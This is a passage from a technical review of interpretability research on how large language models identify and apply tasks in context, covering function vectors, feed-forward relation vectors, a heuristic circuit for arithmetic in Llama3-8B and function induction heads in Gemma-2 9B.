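This result follows partly from the architecture. A head's output is always a weighted sum of values, so the contributions of examples add up as long as their values stay the same. But the team fitted one weight for each place in the prompt and used the same weights for all the heads and a whole batch of prompts. The attention formula doesn't guarantee that shared weights will work. The measurements also cover only how the vector forms, and later layers may still combine it with the question word in a nonlinear way.

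On ordinary prompts, the weights depended mostly on position, with later examples getting more attention. Wang and colleagues then mixed in ambiguous examples, which fit more than one task. "Put → put" could illustrate either the past tense or copying, while "go → went" can only illustrate the past tense. There were about two ambiguous examples for every unambiguous one.

In a past-tense task, three of the ten examples were unambiguous. When the examples couldn't exchange information, these three received 32% of the attention on the examples, roughly their share by number. When information could pass between examples, the three received 61%. In other settings, the heads gave more attention to unambiguous examples even without this exchange. Giving the ambiguous examples keys taken from unambiguous ones could remove this difference.

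An exchange between examples can affect the function vector in two ways. It can change which examples the heads attend to, through the queries and keys, or what the heads copy from them, through the values. The team switched each effect on and off separately. If F(1, 0) is the accuracy with the changed queries and keys but the original values, and so on, the contribution of the queries and keys is

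½ [F(1, 0) − F(0, 0)] + ½ [F(1, 1) − F(0, 1)]

Suppose accuracy is 40% with neither change, 60% with only the queries and keys changed, 45% with only the values changed, and 70% with both. Changing the queries and keys then adds 20 points with the original values and 25 with the changed ones, so their contribution is the average, 22.5 points. The values contribute the remaining 7.5 points of the 30-point gain. In the experiments, changing the queries and keys usually contributed more and improved accuracy more consistently than changing the values, which sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

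Selection by position alone, as in Theorem C.1, is therefore not enough for a prompt with examples. Position still influences attention, but the model also has to find the examples that identify the task.

The heads also do more than match the new question to similar examples. In most of the ambiguous tasks, replacing the examples that feed into the last position's query damaged the function vector more than replacing the question word. Capitalisation was the main exception. Many theoretical models of in-context learning rely on matching the question to the examples, so they may not describe these heads well.

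### Applying a relation by adding a vector

Once the model has identified the task, it still has to find the capital or the past tense. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, tracked this step by applying the final matrix to the residual stream after each layer. When they asked GPT2-Medium for the capital of Poland, the top word was "Poland" from layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 to the end. The switch usually came with the update from a feed-forward layer. Models with 124 million to 176 billion weights showed a similar sequence, with the input word first and the answer after it, and the sequence was clearer in the larger models.

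As in the small networks of Ramesh and colleagues, this readout can miss an answer that an earlier layer already holds. But Merullo and colleagues also intervened on the model directly. They recorded the vector that the feed-forward layer added when the readout changed from "Poland" to "Warsaw". They then gave the model a meaningless repeating sequence, "table mug free China table mug free", which it would normally continue with "China". When they replaced the feed-forward updates in layers 18 to 23 with the recorded vector, "Beijing" became the top prediction.

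Across all countries and territories, the intervention moved the correct capital from about 10th to about 3rd in the model's ranking and made it the top word in 21.3% of cases. A vector for capitalising a word succeeded in 53.5% of cases, and one for the past tense in 7.8%. In GPT-J, the effect was strong for capitalisation but smaller for the other two tasks.

Unlike the recorded vector, the table in Theorem C.1 has a separate value for each pair of input and function. If the same vector turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" and "China" into "Beijing", then the offset from a country's vector to its capital's must be roughly the same for every country. The model can then store the relation once instead of separately for each of the 248 countries and territories in the dataset. Training encodes the individual facts in the arrangement of the words' vectors.

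This can only be part of how the model finds capitals, because the vector usually fails to make the correct capital the top prediction. The feed-forward layers may write one component that all countries share and another that is specific to Poland. The experiment doesn't separate the two.

A single shared vector can't work for some relations, for the same reason that a simple sum couldn't give the right answers for S and W. Antonyms run in both directions, so the same vector would have to favour "cold" over "hot" when the input is "hot", and "hot" over "cold" when the input is "cold".

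Even so, the antonym function vector of Todd and colleagues made GPT-J produce the right antonym in 48% of cases without any examples. They point out that no simple offset between word vectors can do this. The layers after the function vector must therefore combine it with the input word, as the hidden units in the lookup table combine a task token with a data token.

Merullo and colleagues also report that the feed-forward layers matter much less when the prompt already contains the answer. If a prompt lists several coloured objects and asks for the colour of one, the model can copy the colour from the prompt, so removing feed-forward updates does relatively little harm. This agrees with the experiments on small models, where attention could retrieve what the prompt contained.

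### One subtraction in Llama 3

Arithmetic resembles the task of Ramesh and colleagues more closely because the prompt names the function. In "226 − 68 =", the minus sign acts as a task token and the two numbers are data tokens. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how such prompts are processed by Llama3-8B, which represents every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. To find which parts matter, they replaced the output of one attention head or feed-forward layer at a time with its output on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =".

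Very few attention heads mattered, and each copied information from one position, either a number or the operator, to the equals sign. The feed-forward layers had a larger effect, and those in the second half of the model acted mainly at the equals sign. The circuit made up of these heads and feed-forward layers accounted for 96% of the model's performance on the study's measure. Trained classifiers could read the answer reliably only at the equals sign and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards, where the circuit consists entirely of feed-forward layers. This is stronger evidence than a readout through the final matrix.

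The results so far match the division of work that Ramesh and colleagues propose. The team then looked at single hidden units, which they treat as key-value pairs, following Geva and colleagues. About 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the correct answers. Most of them respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For example, one unit in layer 24 activates on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and its value vector makes numbers in that range more likely.

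That unit alone can't tell 158 from 168. Suppose that a second unit responds to results from 140 to 160 and a third to results that end in 8, and that each adds 1 to the score of every number that fits its pattern:

| Candidate | 150 to 180 | 140 to 160 | Ends in 8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Only 158 fits all three patterns, so it gets the highest score, although no unit stores "226 − 68 = 158". The first unit is real, and the other two are invented to keep the example short. The third unit needs only the last digits, 6 and 8, because they determine that the difference ends in 8. The actual model combines many more units, some of which respond to a single number and prepare information for later layers.

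Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operator to at least one pattern that people can recognise. There are 501,501 possible additions in which both numbers and their sum lie between 0 and 1,000, so a table with one unit for each pair of inputs, as in Theorem C.1, would need 501,501 units. Each unit in Llama3-8B responds to a broader set of inputs, and these sets overlap, so the model needs far fewer units.

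The important units also depend on the operator. About 45% of those important for each operator were important for that operator only. The rest took part in at least one other operation, whereas in the theorem's table each unit belongs to a single function. The team selected only prompts that the model answers correctly, so the 96% applies only to correct answers.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* gives a different account of addition, in which the feed-forward layers mainly approximate the size of the answer and the attention layers mainly do modular addition, such as working out whether the answer is even or odd. If so, attention carries out part of the function instead of only delivering the inputs. Nikankin and colleagues object that the models in that study had extra training on arithmetic, so those models' circuits may not be typical.

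Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix. Position along the helix's axis can encode a number's size, and position around the circle can encode its remainder. They propose that the models add two numbers by combining their helices into one for the sum, much as Nanda and colleagues' small network combined waves.

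Explanations based on waves and explanations based on lookup units may partly describe the same thing. A unit that responds to results ending in 8 repeats its response every ten numbers, so one can describe it as a table entry or as a wave. This overlap doesn't settle the disagreement about attention. Models may differ, or the same model may use both routes.

### Two functions in one pass

One function vector can sometimes specify two operations. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model might have to name the capital of the last country. Todd and colleagues built a vector for this task from those of three simpler ones:

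last capital = last word + first capital − first word

Here, "last word" and "first word" are tasks that copy a word from the list. In GPT-J, the results varied widely:

| Task, applied to the last word | Ten examples | Function vector from the task itself | Vector built from simpler tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalise the word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
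| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The arithmetic works best when choosing a word and transforming it are separate operations. Todd and colleagues suggest that the model may use different mechanisms for the two. Combining them resembles composing a permutation with a bijection, the only kind of pair that the networks of Ramesh and colleagues could compose directly. The result is the same whether the model picks "France" and then finds its capital, or finds all the capitals and then picks the last.

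In the same table, GPT-J gives the past tense of the last word in a list in 89% of cases when shown ten examples, but the function vector from such prompts achieves only 18%, so the model must be using something this vector doesn't contain. Perhaps the ten heads, which the team chose for their average effect over many tasks, don't include those that pick a word from a list. Hendel and colleagues tested only simple tasks with one-token answers, and they also caution that more complex tasks may need more than one vector.

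The task is harder when a second function needs the result of the first. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models additions in which every answer is one too high: 1 + 1 = 3, 2 + 2 = 5, 3 + 3 = ?. To answer 7, the model has to add the numbers and then add 1, without writing out the 6. All six models tested could do this to some extent, and accuracy rose with the number of examples. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect with eight examples.

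The team traced the extra 1 through Gemma-2 9B by replacing activations with those from a prompt of ordinary additions. They propose the following steps:

1. At the equals sign in "1 + 1 = 3", the early layers have already worked out that 2 should come next.
2. At the position of the 3, heads that attend one position back register that the answer differs from the expected one.
3. At the last equals sign, a group of heads attends to the answers in the examples and writes "add 1" into the residual stream. The team calls them function induction heads.
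4. Heads in the last two layers combine this with the rest of the calculation.

The circuit has the same two stages as an induction head, but it transfers a difference between two numbers instead of a token. The circuit also selects by content, because the model has to detect that the answers are wrong.

With 16 examples, Gemma-2 9B gave the off-by-one answer in 86% of cases. When the team replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with those from ordinary additions, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. The function induction heads are therefore necessary for the extra step but not for the addition itself.

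Adding the heads' outputs in another context, where the model should write 3 after the lines "2 = 2" and "3 =", also makes 4 more likely. Each head supplies a different part of the function. For example, one makes the number after the input more likely, another makes the input itself less likely, and a third makes all larger digits more likely. Nine heads together, including three weaker ones, produce the complete shift by one.

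These heads select the function and may also execute part of it. A fixed vector that went straight into the prediction would raise the scores of the same digits after every input. To raise the score of 4 after 3 and of 5 after 4, either the heads must write something different for each input, or later layers must combine the heads' output with the input digit. Ye and colleagues leave the role of the feed-forward layers to future work, so it isn't yet clear how much of the execution takes place inside attention.

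In Llama 2 7B, the function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, near the end of the model, while the function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues identified all come before layer 20. The model therefore seems to select a second function after it has carried out most of the first. Theorem C.2 describes a similar arrangement, in which each layer selects and applies one function and passes the result on. The work in a large model is thus divided over several rounds of attention and feed-forward layers within a single pass, rather than one stage of each.

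The same six heads in Gemma-2 9B also help with three other tasks that shift an answer: adding 2 to a sum, choosing the letter after the right answer to a multiple-choice question, and moving letters two places along the alphabet. Replacing these heads' outputs substantially lowered accuracy on all three. The model kept some accuracy on the two letter tasks, so other parts of it must contribute.

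Addition in base 8 shows a limit of this mechanism. The model seems to add in base 10 first and then correct the result. For 60 + 16, the answer is 76 in both bases. For 25 + 16, base 10 gives 41 and base 8 gives 43, so the last digit must go up by 2. For 13 + 35, base 10 gives 48 and base 8 gives 50, so both digits must change. Ye and colleagues tested each type with 100 prompts of 32 examples. The model left the sum alone in 93% of the cases that needed no correction. It made the right correction in only 14% of the cases where the last digit had to change and 16% where both did. Without the six heads, it never made any correction. The heads can pass on a shift such as "add 2", but the model mostly failed to learn from the examples when to apply it.
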